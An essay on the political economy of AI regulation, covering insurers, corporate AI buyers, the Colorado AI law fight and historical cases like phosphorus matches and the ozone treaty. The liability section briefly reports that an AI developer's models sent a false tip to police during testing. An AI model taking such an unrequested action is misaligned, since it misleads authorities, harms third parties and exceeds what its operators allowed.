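Insurers still lobby against manufacturers when their own main product is at stake. In December 2026 the American Property Casualty Insurance Association joined seven other organisations in asking Congress to strengthen a bill on the right to repair cars (Hemenway 2026, *APCIA Joins Push for Congress to Strengthen Right-to-Repair Protections*). Such a law would make it easier for independent garages to get what they need for repairs, and cheaper repairs would reduce what insurers pay in claims.

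No comparable public campaign by insurers for frontier AI oversight has emerged, though some may have supported the FRONTIER Act in private.

### Which insurers might lobby

Insurers do well on two of the five questions about any industry. They have money, strong trade associations and long experience in state capitals, and most of them do not depend on AI developers for revenue. The answers to the others vary with the kind of insurance:

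| Insurers | Do they lose from unsafe AI? | Have they a cheaper way out? | What rule would they want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Yes, under policies that do not mention AI | Yes, an exclusion at renewal | Clear and limited liability |
| Cyber | Yes, and increasingly | Partly: they can raise prices and exclude the largest attacks | Incident reports, secure software, limits on models that can hack |
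| Life | Only in a disaster with many deaths | Hardly any | Safeguards against biological weapons |
| AI specialists | Yes, but they also profit from the demand for cover | No, AI is their whole business | Safety standards, audits, compulsory insurance |
| A compulsory catastrophe pool | Yes, up to the limit of its cover | No, if the law forbids exclusions | Safety rules, but also a cap on liability |

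General liability insurers, including most of the largest companies that filed AI exclusions, are unlikely to campaign for frontier AI oversight. Insurers that specialize in AI want the rules closest to such oversight, but they are small and sell to the companies the rules would affect. Life insurers have a direct interest in preventing the worst disasters, but that interest is probably too small to justify paying for a campaign.

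Among insurers, cyber insurers are the most promising advocates for AI safety regulation. Their losses from AI could become frequent enough to measure, and they mostly have no contracts with the companies that build the models. They would want some of what frontier AI oversight requires, such as incident reports and tests of a model's hacking ability. For now they can still raise prices or narrow their cover, and they may lobby for safer models only if AI-driven attacks become so common that clients will no longer accept these changes.

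## Companies that buy AI

An insurer can exclude AI from its policies, but a bank or airline that relies on AI for its daily work is exposed to its failures. Unlike car insurers, though, it has a contract with the seller and can threaten to buy elsewhere. American grocers and restaurant chains made that threat to vegetable growers in 2006, and within a few years they were also asking Congress for a food safety law.

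### How grocers came to want a food safety law

In September 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told people not to eat fresh spinach, because some of it carried a dangerous strain of E. coli. The outbreak made 204 people ill, and three of them died. Investigators traced it to a single 2.8-acre field in California (Calvin, 2007, *Outbreak Linked to Spinach Forces Reassessment of Food Safety Practices*). Shops sold no fresh spinach for five days. Over the six months to late February 2007, sales of bagged spinach were 43% lower than a year earlier, so contamination from one field hurt growers across the industry.

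The FDA had offered growers voluntary safety guidelines since 1998, and many grocers already required their suppliers to follow them. According to Produce Processing's *Buyer group writes to industry associations, calls for food safety pipeline* (2007), after the outbreak eight buyers, including Kroger, Safeway, Costco and the restaurant supplier Sysco, wrote to the growers' three trade associations and demanded measurable, enforceable standards for leafy greens by 15 December. They threatened to set up their own certification scheme otherwise. Their organiser, Tim York of the buying cooperative Markon, told Progressive Grocer, in *Highly perishable*, that he did not oppose government regulation but found it slow.

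York was right about speed. The Western Growers Association, which represents growers in California and Arizona, led the work on a marketing agreement, a voluntary scheme that the state supervises. Companies that signed could handle greens only from farms that followed set practices, such as testing well water monthly. By April 2007 they handled more than 99% of California's leafy greens. Congress took nearly four more years to pass a law.

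The private rules had gaps, though. Companies could leave the agreement each year, and it did not cover imported greens or farms that sold directly to the public. Some large buyers also thought it too weak. In October 2007 the supermarket chain Publix told suppliers to meet a stricter standard that it had written with Walmart, McDonald's, Disney and others. Farms would have to keep their fields at least a mile from large cattle feedlots and pay for the audits. Western Growers called this the start of a food safety "arms race" and asked whether the buyers would share the cost. Perishable Pundit's *Food Safety 'Arms War' Claimed* defended Publix's right to set its own terms, but pointed out that nobody had data showing that either standard made produce safer.

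Audits were another weakness, because suppliers often chose and paid their own auditors. In 2008 a private inspector gave the Peanut Corporation of America a "superior" certificate. Within months the company was at the centre of an outbreak that sickened nearly 700 people and that officials linked to at least nine deaths, according to Medical Xpress (2009). *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (Lytton and McAllister, 2014) describes this conflict of interest as a feature of any system in which the inspected company pays the inspector.

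Parts of the food industry therefore turned to the government. In January 2007 the United Fresh Produce Association, whose members include growers and buyers, said that consumers would trust only mandatory safety standards with federal oversight. The National Restaurant Association also wanted federal rules. Its safety director, Donna Garren, said in The Produce News' *Buyers play top role in enforcing food safety* that until those rules existed, buyers would be "the enforcement body". In a survey cited in the same article, the share of shoppers who were confident in supermarket food fell from 82% in 2006 to 66% in 2007.

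By 2010, the trade bodies of both grocers and food makers backed the bill that became the Food Safety Modernization Act. Food makers had opposed an earlier bill, but in March 2010 an officer of the Grocery Manufacturers Association joined one from the Pew Health Group, a charity's health programme, to urge Congress to pass the new one (Hearne and Brackett, *Finish the Congressional Plate*, 2010). This was the kind of alliance that Yandle described. Grocers wanted the FDA to have the power to order recalls and every food manufacturer to have a safety plan (FMI, *Food Safety Modernization Act Passes for the Third Time*, 2010). President Obama signed the Act in January 2011.

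Small farms resisted, and the National Sustainable Agriculture Coalition campaigned for an amendment by Senator Jon Tester of Montana that would exempt small producers from the main requirements. Thirty industry groups, including United Fresh and the American Meat Institute, opposed it, according to Food Safety News' *Food and Ag Groups Rally Against Tester Amendment*. Large producers had a good safety argument, since contamination on any farm could hurt everyone's sales. They also had a commercial reason, because the same rules would be more expensive for small farms to meet. Congress kept the exemption.

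Grocers and restaurants could support the Act easily because most of the new work fell on farms, food factories and importers. But the AI rules lawmakers have proposed often also put duties on companies that buy AI.

### Who pays when an AI agent makes a mistake

Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines use AI agents in a growing share of their operations, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Some rent a model directly from its developer, while others rent it from a cloud provider, whose terms then apply.

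Software suppliers commonly cap what they will pay for a customer's losses at about a year's fees. They may also offer an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised, with conditions, to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. Promises to pay for an AI agent's mistakes are much rarer.

Suppose a travel company uses a rented model to run a booking agent, and the agent misreads a notice from a hotel chain and cancels 5,000 customers' rooms. Rebooking costs $400 per customer, or $2 million. The customers claim the money from the travel company because their contract is with it. If the model supplier's liability is capped at $300,000, the travel company bears at least $1.7 million, or 85% of the loss. It bears the whole loss if it cannot prove that the error came from the model rather than its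 own instructions. Its insurance may also exclude losses caused by AI.

Legislators could change this by letting customers claim from the developer too. The result would then depend on how the law divides the bill. Suppose a court finds the developer 40% at fault:

| Rule | If the travel company can pay | If the travel company is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can claim only from the travel company | It pays $2 million and recovers at most $300,000 | Customers get little or nothing |
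| Each company pays for its own share of the fault | It pays $1.2 million and the developer $800,000 | Customers get $800,000 from the developer |
| Joint and several liability | Customers can collect $2 million from either company, which can then claim the other's share | The developer pays $2 million |

Joint and several liability worries developers most, because they usually have more money than the companies that deploy their models, which makes them the obvious ones to sue. But a developer can undo much of either rule by contract. If its terms require the travel company to indemnify it against customers' claims, the travel company has to pay the developer's $800,000, unless the law voids such clauses.

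### Liability in place of safety rules

In 2026 the Trump administration made liability its main answer to demands for AI safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent ruled out having the government shield AI companies from liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). On 9 October, after Anthropic admitted that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm.

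Existing law may not make anyone pay when an AI agent causes harm. The main US law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. According to Stanciuc, the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that current law might hold nobody responsible if an agent did something for which a person could be prosecuted. There are also few precedents on how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland it was unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

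Two proposals in Congress would settle part of this in the buyers' favour. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer would be liable unless it had reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Trahan's draft could help a company in the travel agent's position far more than any safety plan a developer might publish.

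Liability and safety rules can also support each other. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wants companies to pay for the damage they cause, but he objects to people who use liability as an argument against regulation and argues that liability is pointless without rules suited to AI (Marcus, *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, 2026). Such rules would help a business that sued a developer, because a compulsory safety plan or incident report would give it evidence of what the developer had known. This gives buyers an indirect reason to support frontier AI oversight, since they would benefit only if something went wrong and they went to court.

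### The fight over Colorado's AI law

In May 2024 Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the first broad state AI law in the United States, which divided duties between the companies that develop AI and the companies that use it. The law aimed to prevent discrimination when companies use AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Companies using AI had many of the duties, including writing a risk management policy and assessing each system's likely effects. Polis signed with reservations, and a month later he, the attorney general and the law's sponsors called for changes.

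A first attempt to amend the law failed in the spring of 2025. One reason, the privacy lawyer David Stauss told IAPP in *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*, was a dispute between the makers of AI models and the companies deploying them over which side should answer for a model's uses. Polis called a special session that August. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence the main bill, according to an Axios Denver count that Simon cites in *Colorado's AI Act*. Amazon and large healthcare companies were among those that hired several.

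The bill came from Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader in the state senate and a sponsor of the 2024 law. He had negotiated it with a group in which public interest and labour organisations worked alongside schools, hospitals, banks and small businesses, according to the privacy group EPIC (2025), which supported the bill. The bill dropped most of the 2024 law's paperwork for deployers but kept the duty to tell people about AI decisions and explain them. It also made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for discrimination.

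Rodriguez announced a deal on Sunday 24 August, but it collapsed the next morning. It failed partly because he had made the liability provision harsher by removing clauses that protected companies in some circumstances. He offered to drop the provision, but too late to save the deal. He told the senate that business, consumer advocates, labour and educators had agreed, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability" (The Colorado Sun, 2025). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, said the deal "fell short" (Kiowa County Press).

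Business was less united than Rodriguez's account suggests. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the liability provision "harmful", according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025), but hospitals and banks had negotiated alongside unions on a bill that would have made AI developers pay. This is the clearest case so far of companies that buy AI working against those that make it. The only measure that passed delayed the 2024 law from February to June 2026.

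Simon, writing soon afterwards, saw the delay as proof that the law was resilient, because the industry had spent so much and changed nothing of substance. But in October 2025 Polis appointed a working group that met in private, where business and technology groups often opposed civil rights and labour groups. Many of the buyers were siding with the developers again. The group agreed unanimously on a new framework in March 2026, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). Loren Furman, the Chamber's president and a member of the group, was particularly pleased with how the framework assigned liability and with its ban on new private lawsuits.

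The federal government added pressure. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block the 2024 law, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. A court then suspended enforcement because a replacement was likely. The senate passed the new bill by 34 votes to 1 and the house by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. The three versions compare as follows:

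| | 2024 law | August 2025 rewrite | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers' main duties | Risk policy, impact assessments, notices, explanations | Notices, explanations, correction of personal data | Notices, explanations, correction of personal data, human review where commercially reasonable |
| Developers' main duties | Documents on the system, including its risks of discrimination | Disclosures about the system | Documents on intended uses, training data and known limits |
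| Who pays for discrimination | Not divided between them by the law | Either can have to pay the whole sum | Each pays for its share of the fault |
| Result | Replaced before it took effect | Failed | Applies from January 2027 |

Each side gave up the provision that the other most disliked. Deployers no longer face the risk policies and impact assessments, and developers no longer face joint liability. A developer is also not liable under the new liability section if a deployer used its system for a purpose the developer had neither intended nor sold it for. In return, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) voids any contract in which one company agrees to cover the cost of the other's own discrimination. A developer can no longer use its standard terms to make a hospital or a small lender pay that cost.

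Some buyers got even better terms. Hospitals and other health providers are exempt from most of the act, except when they use AI in employment decisions. Insurers covered by an older state law on algorithms count as complying, and lenders can rely on the notices they already send under federal credit law. These exemptions avoid duplicate paperwork, but they also show what well-organised buyers ask for first. The dispute may continue, because the Federal Trade Commission suggested in July that federal law might preempt even the new version, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

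Colorado's AI law deals with discrimination, which has little to do with catastrophic risk, so the dispute over it is weak evidence about how hospitals or banks would treat a rule on frontier models. It does suggest that they will oppose AI developers over who pays, and will settle once the costs are reasonable and their own duties are light.

### The European companies' letter

In Europe, buyers asked for less regulation even where the duties fell on their suppliers. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives signed an open letter asking the European Commission for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The signers included the heads of Airbus, the bank BNP Paribas, the supermarket chain Carrefour and the medical equipment maker Philips. They said European rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex, and that this put Europe's competitiveness at risk.

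The signatories wanted to delay two sets of duties. The first, due in August 2026, applied to companies that use AI for "high-risk" purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring. Industrial companies had a reason to want more time for these duties, which included human oversight and record keeping. The second set, due in August 2025, applied to developers of general-purpose models. The Act makes these developers give technical information to companies that build on their models, which would have helped Airbus and Carrefour, but their chief executives still asked for a delay.

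The French AI developer Mistral signed the letter alongside the buyers, and General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that had invested in Mistral, had helped set up the group behind the letter. Buyers who sign a joint letter may accept a demand that matters mainly to another signatory.

The Commission ruled out a pause within days, and the duties on general-purpose models began on time. In November 2025 it proposed delaying most of the high-risk duties until December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as machinery until August 2028. The letter was only one influence, since the Commission blamed late technical standards and the US government had also been pressing for looser rules. But the proposed relief went mainly to companies that sell or use high-risk systems, and the final compromise in Colorado similarly relieved deployers.

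### Why buyers side with AI companies

Frontier AI oversight would have a small direct cost for buyers, though cost is the usual argument against regulation. Suppose the audits and assessments in the FRONTIER Act cost a developer in the bill's top tier $50 million a year. Developers in that tier have revenue above $5 billion, so passing on the whole cost would raise prices by 1% at most. A bank that spent $100 million a year on AI would pay up to $1 million more each year. It would at least break even if oversight prevented one $20 million failure every 20 years.

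Buyers have more reason to worry about losing access to a model or getting new ones late. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model. A hospital that ran its patient records on that model could suddenly lose access to it without having done anything wrong. A retailer may fear that foreign competitors will get a better model months earlier. Both fears are reasonable, although a company can reduce the risk of interruption by keeping a second supplier ready.

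Deployers also expect laws that start with developers to cover them later. Colorado's 2024 law and Europe's AI Act both put duties on developers and deployers. The FRONTIER Act does not affect state rules for deployers, so a bank or hospital has less reason to fight it, but also little reason to spend money supporting it.

### Cheaper ways out than lobbying

A business customer that distrusts a model can limit what the model does. The travel company in the example could require a person to approve any cancellation of more than 20 bookings. That would have prevented nearly all of the $2 million loss, but it would have made the service slower.

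A company that buys AI can also demand tests by contract, as the grocers did with spinach. A hospital might require a developer to show the model's error rate on medical records and to give notice before changing the model. Large customers can probably get such terms, though a developer with more demand than it can serve has little need to agree, as Galbraith's theory predicts. The grocers' tests protected shoppers because the spinach they tested was what made people ill, but the hospital's tests would cover only its own use of the model. The hospital has no reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon, and it could not stop the developer from selling to that stranger.

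Switching suppliers is even easier, and companies can now choose Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was good, fast and cheap. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called the trend of US companies using Chinese models a security risk, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

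An open-weight model is an inexpensive way for a buyer to protect itself against any one developer's prices, failures or suspension, but it carries legal risk. A company that downloads a model usually accepts a licence that disclaims all warranties, so if the agent makes a $2 million mistake, no supplier shares the loss. A Chinese developer would also be hard to sue in an American court. Companies that have chosen open-weight models have shown that they value price and control above being able to hold a supplier liable, and they would gain little from rules on OpenAI or Anthropic. They may even lobby against safety rules that restrict open weights.

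### How buyers compare with the grocers

On the five questions, AI's business customers in 2026 look much less likely to campaign than the grocers did:

| Question | Grocers and restaurant chains after 2006 | Companies that buy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Do they lose from unsafe products? | Yes, through lost sales and trust | Yes, through everyday errors, but little from rare disasters |
| Have they a cheaper way out? | Partly, but private standards were voluntary and hard to check | Yes: human approval, contract terms, another supplier |
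| Are they concentrated or organised? | Yes, a few large chains and active trade bodies | Yes in banking, retail and hospitals, but AI competes with many other issues |
| Would the rule they want reduce catastrophic risk? | It dealt with the outbreaks they feared | Mostly not: they want developers to pay for errors |
| Have they money, access and independence? | Yes, because growers needed them more than they needed any one grower | Money and access, but often dependence on a few developers and cloud providers |

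Banks are the most plausible exception. They already have to satisfy regulators about the software they rely on, and a few very large banks could each justify paying for a campaign alone. Hackers who use AI also target banks, whichever company built the model, and no contract protects banks from these attacks. Banks could therefore want incident reports and limits on AI models' hacking ability for the same reasons as cyber insurers. They would probably oppose an emergency power to switch off their own systems without notice.

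Hospitals, retailers and airlines have a stronger interest in liability. If one of their trade bodies opposes AI developers, it will most likely be over a bill like Trahan's, which would move the cost of an agent's mistakes to the company that built the model. Developers might then test their models more carefully, including for dangers that their customers never see.

A shared failure could bring buyers closer to the grocers' position. Spinach growers and sellers lost months of sales because shoppers could not tell which bags were safe. If one widely used model failed badly enough for customers to avoid every company's AI agents, careful businesses would lose money too, and they could not win those customers back by negotiating a better contract or switching suppliers.

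## Past cases of competitors who asked for safety rules

Grocers asked for rules on their suppliers. Some companies have instead supported rules on their own industry or a competing one, because they expected the rules to cost their competitors more. The chemical maker DuPont, the cigarette maker Philip Morris, Diamond Match and the American dairy industry all did this. Their campaigns helped end a disfiguring disease and protect the ozone layer, but another campaign led to a tax on a harmless food.

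### The poisonous match

In 1900 ordinary American matches lit on any rough surface because their heads contained white phosphorus. Workers in match factories breathed the fumes and carried particles to their mouths on their hands. Most doctors thought the poison entered through decayed teeth. The resulting disease, which workers called "phossy jaw", killed the jawbone. Surgeons often had to remove the whole jaw, and some patients died.

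Some match manufacturers said that serious cases of phosphorus poisoning had stopped 20 years earlier. In 1908 and 1909, federal agents studying the work of women and children visited 15 of the country's 16 match factories and found 16 cases. John Andrews, an economist who ran the American Association for Labor Legislation (AALL), a group of reform-minded academics, then visited workers' homes near three of the factories and found 82. His report for the Bureau of Labor (1910) described a modern factory with 40 recorded cases. In 15 of them, the worker had lost one or both jaws. About 65% of the industry's 3,591 workers, including 95% of the women, were exposed to phosphorus fumes.

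A safe substitute for white phosphorus already existed. The French government had a monopoly on matches, and compensating sick workers cut into its profits. Its chemists found that phosphorus sesquisulphide worked as well as white phosphorus, which France banned in 1897. Like the car insurers, the French government paid for the harm, but it also owned the factories, so it could change the product.

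American companies could not switch so easily. One had put thousands of boxes of safe matches on sale a few years before Andrews's report. They cost less than 5% more to make, but customers did not know about the danger of white phosphorus and would not pay extra, so the company gave up. Diamond Match, the largest manufacturer, owned the American patent on the substitute and promised in writing to share it with competitors on equal terms if the government banned white phosphorus.

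Diamond did not start the campaign for a ban, though. *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* (Moss, 1994) cites an AALL leader's recollection that Diamond began to cooperate only after the reformers had documented cases among its own workers. Diamond had denied that the cases existed, and its dentist had apparently overlooked them to keep his job.

Diamond's first offer to share the patent was also less generous than it sounded. In 1910 the smaller manufacturers signed a licence that controlled, among other things, how they packed their matches. When a congressional committee asked whether they thought the licence was a good business deal, their representative said they had signed "through fear of impending legislation". Diamond revised the terms in December 1910 and soon afterwards handed the patent to trustees. The trustees asked President Taft to call on Diamond to abandon the patent, and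 the Commissioner of Patents then cancelled it.

The reformers still had to find a legal way to ban the match. No state wanted to act first and drive its factories away, and Congress had no power to regulate business within a single state. The AALL therefore drafted a federal tax high enough to end production. The House passed it by 162 votes to 31 on 28 March 1912, according to the congressional vote database Voteview, and Taft signed it on 9 April. From July 1913 manufacturers owed 2 cents for every hundred white phosphorus matches. A box of 500 to 1,000 matches sold for about 5 cents, so the tax would have added 10 to 20 cents to the price.

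Manufacturers stopped making white phosphorus matches after the law passed, according to *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996). The socialist editor Daniel De Leon complained in *An Open Letter* (1913) that the law had let factories go on poisoning workers for nearly 15 months after Taft signed it. His criticism is fair, because the law's supporters already had a substitute.

Workers gained most from the tax. Diamond no longer had to worry that competitors would undercut a safer match, but it gave up the patent that could have made the law much more profitable. Its competitors had to change their recipe but needed no expensive new equipment.

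Historians disagree about how much credit business deserves. Ward (1926), in *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks*, wrote that Diamond "generously" shared its patent. Later historians such as Gabriel Kolko argued that big companies controlled many of the reforms of this period. Moss falls between them, arguing that companies mattered but depended on academics and middle-class reformers to start the work. The match campaign fits Moss's view best, since the AALL found the cases Diamond had denied and wrote the bill.

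European governments had first tried regulating the poison, with rules on ventilation, dental checks and factory design. The rules were expensive enough to help drive small manufacturers out of business, yet workers still fell ill. By 1895 Belgian manufacturers were so tired of the rules that they said they would accept a ban if other countries adopted one too. A ban protected workers better, but the larger companies may have gained more from strict precautions.

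The American tax applied only to matches. In 1925 Ward's investigators found 14 cases of the disease, two of them fatal, in three factories that used white phosphorus in fireworks. One manufacturer asked for a federal ban and said it would keep using the phosphorus until its competitors stopped. In January 1926 the fireworks makers' association voted to support the government's efforts to remove the phosphorus.

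### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if science showed they were dangerous.

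The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but DuPont opposed further limits for years. Smith (1998) says the company led the industry's resistance, set up a lobby group and denied that the evidence justified cuts. In a 1986 position statement, DuPont explained that it had expected any damage to come slowly enough to allow more research before more rules.

In 1986 DuPont changed its position and began lobbying for a binding international agreement. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC use by about 1999. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, still refused to stop production on 4 March 1988, but three weeks later the company announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* put its CFC sales at $600 million a year, about a quarter of the world's supply. These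 sales made up only about 2% of its revenue.

Scholars and campaigners disagree about why DuPont changed its position. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, emphasise profit. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont had promising alternatives that could earn more. But few customers would buy these more expensive alternatives while CFCs remained legal, so an international limit would create a market for them.

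Substitutes alone do not explain when DuPont came to support regulation, because the company had begun to look for them in the 1970s. A Greenpeace campaign paper, *Du Pont*, says the company suspended this research after President Reagan took office, when it no longer expected new rules. If so, the prospect of regulation helped produce the substitutes, which in turn helped produce support for regulation.

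DuPont gave scientific evidence as its reason. Joseph Glas, one of its executives, wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's view had developed with the best available science. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and research flights confirmed in 1987 that chlorine was the cause, but Heckert still refused a phase-out. On 15 March 1988, a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, where most of DuPont's customers lived. The company's commercial prospects had hardly changed since Heckert's letter, so the panel's report, or embarrassment over it, best explains why DuPont then agreed to a phase-out.

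DuPont wanted a treaty because it feared unequal national rules. American producers had already lost their spray-can business while European competitors kept most of theirs, and Congress was considering further limits. In 1987 DuPont told Congress that no immediate crisis called for "unilateral regulation". A treaty would put the same limits on its European competitors. Maxwell and Briscoe list the threat of US regulation and the discovery of the ozone hole among the pressures on the company.

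Profit therefore made a ban affordable for DuPont, and the threat of an American law made a treaty attractive. The timing of its action depended largely on the evidence. *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a case study from the business school INSEAD, asks why the company did not do the same in the early 1970s. One answer is that no government was then close to forcing it to.

After the treaty, small companies such as Petroferm in Florida began competing with DuPont to replace CFCs, according to The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?*. Makers of refrigerators and foam had to redesign their products and pay more for chemicals.

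The first substitutes were only a partial improvement because they still damaged ozone, as Multinational Monitor (1990) pointed out while DuPont's lobby group was telling Congress that they could remain in use well into the 21st century. Governments added them to the treaty in 1992. The next substitutes did not harm ozone but warmed the climate. In 2020 Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business, supported a US law to phase those down as well, and it already sold the replacements.

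The treaty has nevertheless worked very well. The ozone hole over Antarctica peaked in 2000 at 28.4 million square kilometres, according to a timeline by Bass Connections, a Duke University research programme. In 2022 a United Nations scientific panel forecast that the Antarctic ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2066. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that the treaty would prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That estimate assumes that there would otherwise have been no controls at all, but national laws might have brought some of the benefit without the treaty.

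### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

In the 1990s, Philip Morris and other tobacco companies sued to stop the FDA from regulating cigarettes. The Supreme Court ruled for them in 2000, holding that Congress had not given the FDA that power. Philip Morris then spent most of the next decade asking Congress to give it to the FDA.

Philip Morris supported the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, as did the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other large health charities. Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes, and its Marlboro brand alone had about 40% of the market. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, which critics nicknamed the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". President Obama signed it in June 2009.

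The 2009 Tobacco Control Act, which Philip Morris supported, limited cigarette advertising, making it harder for smaller brands to win customers from the company's Marlboro. Any cigarette introduced after 15 February 2007 also needed the FDA's permission unless the agency found it substantially equivalent to an older one, but Marlboro was already on sale by then. Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies sued over the marketing rules in August 2009, and Philip Morris did not join them. The courts upheld most of the law.

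Profit was probably not Philip Morris's only motive for seeking regulation. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied the company's internal documents and concluded in 2005 that it also wanted to repair its reputation and improve its position in lawsuits. Its poor public image was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale.

The law gave the public some protection. It banned sweet and fruit flavours in cigarettes, prohibited misleading words such as "light", and let the FDA limit harmful ingredients. However, it exempted menthol, the most popular flavour, and barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero. In response to the ban on "light", Philip Morris renamed Marlboro Lights as Marlboro Gold. The FDA did not propose a limit on nicotine until January 2025, more than 15 years after the law passed.

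About 21% of American adults smoked in 2009 and 11.5% in 2021, but the rate had been falling since the 1960s. Congress also raised the federal cigarette tax by 62 cents a pack in 2009, and many smokers later switched to e-cigarettes. In 2017 the economist Charles Courtemanche and colleagues estimated that one part of the law, the ban on flavours, reduced teenagers' probability of smoking by about 17%, though it also pushed some of them towards menthol cigarettes, cigars and pipes. The law probably made the public a little safer, while the market leader kept selling its product and gained some protection from competitors.

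### The tax on margarine

A French chemist invented margarine in 1869 as a cheap replacement for butter, and American factories soon made it from beef fat and milk. Dairy farmers, who were losing sales to it, told Congress in 1886 that manufacturers used diseased animals and dangerous chemicals, and that margarine made people ill. Chemists including Charles Chandler of Columbia University testified that it was wholesome. Later margarines contained artery-damaging trans fats, but these came from a process that nobody used then.

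Dairy farmers' one good argument for regulating margarine was that shopkeepers often sold it as butter. A labelling rule would have dealt with this fraud. The Oleomargarine Act of 1886 required marked packages, but it also imposed a tax of 2 cents a pound and yearly licence fees of $600 for manufacturers, $480 for wholesalers and $48 for retailers. The retail fee would have discouraged many small shops from selling margarine.

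The dairy industry later sought further restrictions on margarine, and in 1902 Congress raised the tax on margarine coloured yellow to 10 cents a pound and cut the tax on white margarine to a quarter of a cent. Butter makers could still colour their pale winter butter without paying a tax. Margarine production fell by more than half within two years. Families who bought white margarine often mixed in the dye at home. Congress did not repeal the federal taxes until 1950.

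Dairy farmers gained from these taxes at the expense of margarine makers and of households that could not afford butter. Buyers had a better idea of what they were getting, but their food was no safer. The taxes had one accidental benefit. When the Supreme Court upheld the 1902 tax in McCray v. United States (1904), it helped to show that Congress could use its taxing power to discourage a product. Moss cites the case in explaining how the reformers came to choose a tax on poisonous matches.

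### What separated the useful rules from the sham

All four campaigns served somebody's profits, so a selfish motive does not distinguish a good rule from a bad one. Four other features do so more reliably:

| Case | Was the hazard real? | Was a substitute ready? | Was there independent evidence? | Who wrote the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches, 1912 | Yes | Yes, and it cost less than 5% more to make | Yes, from federal agents and the AALL | The AALL |
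| CFCs, 1987 | Yes | Partly: producers had identified it but needed years to produce it | Yes, from university and government scientists | Governments, under pressure from industry and campaigners |
| Cigarettes, 2009 | Yes | No | Yes, over several decades | Congress, after negotiations with Philip Morris and health groups |
| Margarine, 1886 | No, apart from fraud | Butter was on sale, but it was no safer | Yes, but it favoured margarine | Congress, at the dairy industry's request |

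Companies tend to accept stricter rules when they have a substitute for the restricted product. Diamond and DuPont could support an end to the dangerous product because they had something else to sell. Philip Morris had no safe cigarette, so it supported a law under which cigarettes would stay on the market. American strawberry growers had no cheap substitute for methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, and they obtained exemptions for more than a decade after the Montreal Protocol's 2005 deadline for giving it up.

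Competitors' access to the substitute also matters. If Diamond had kept its patent, the 1912 tax would have left its competitors needing a licence from the company that had lobbied for it, and the law could have strengthened a monopoly while ending phossy jaw.

Independent evidence protects against false claims of danger only if lawmakers act on it. Chemists told Congress that margarine was harmless, but Congress taxed it anyway because the dairy industry had far more votes behind it than a few margarine factories. Evidence from people who aren't neutral can also be useful. Andrews led the campaign against the poisonous match while investigating it, but federal agents had found cases of poisoning before he began, and anyone could check the cases he reported.

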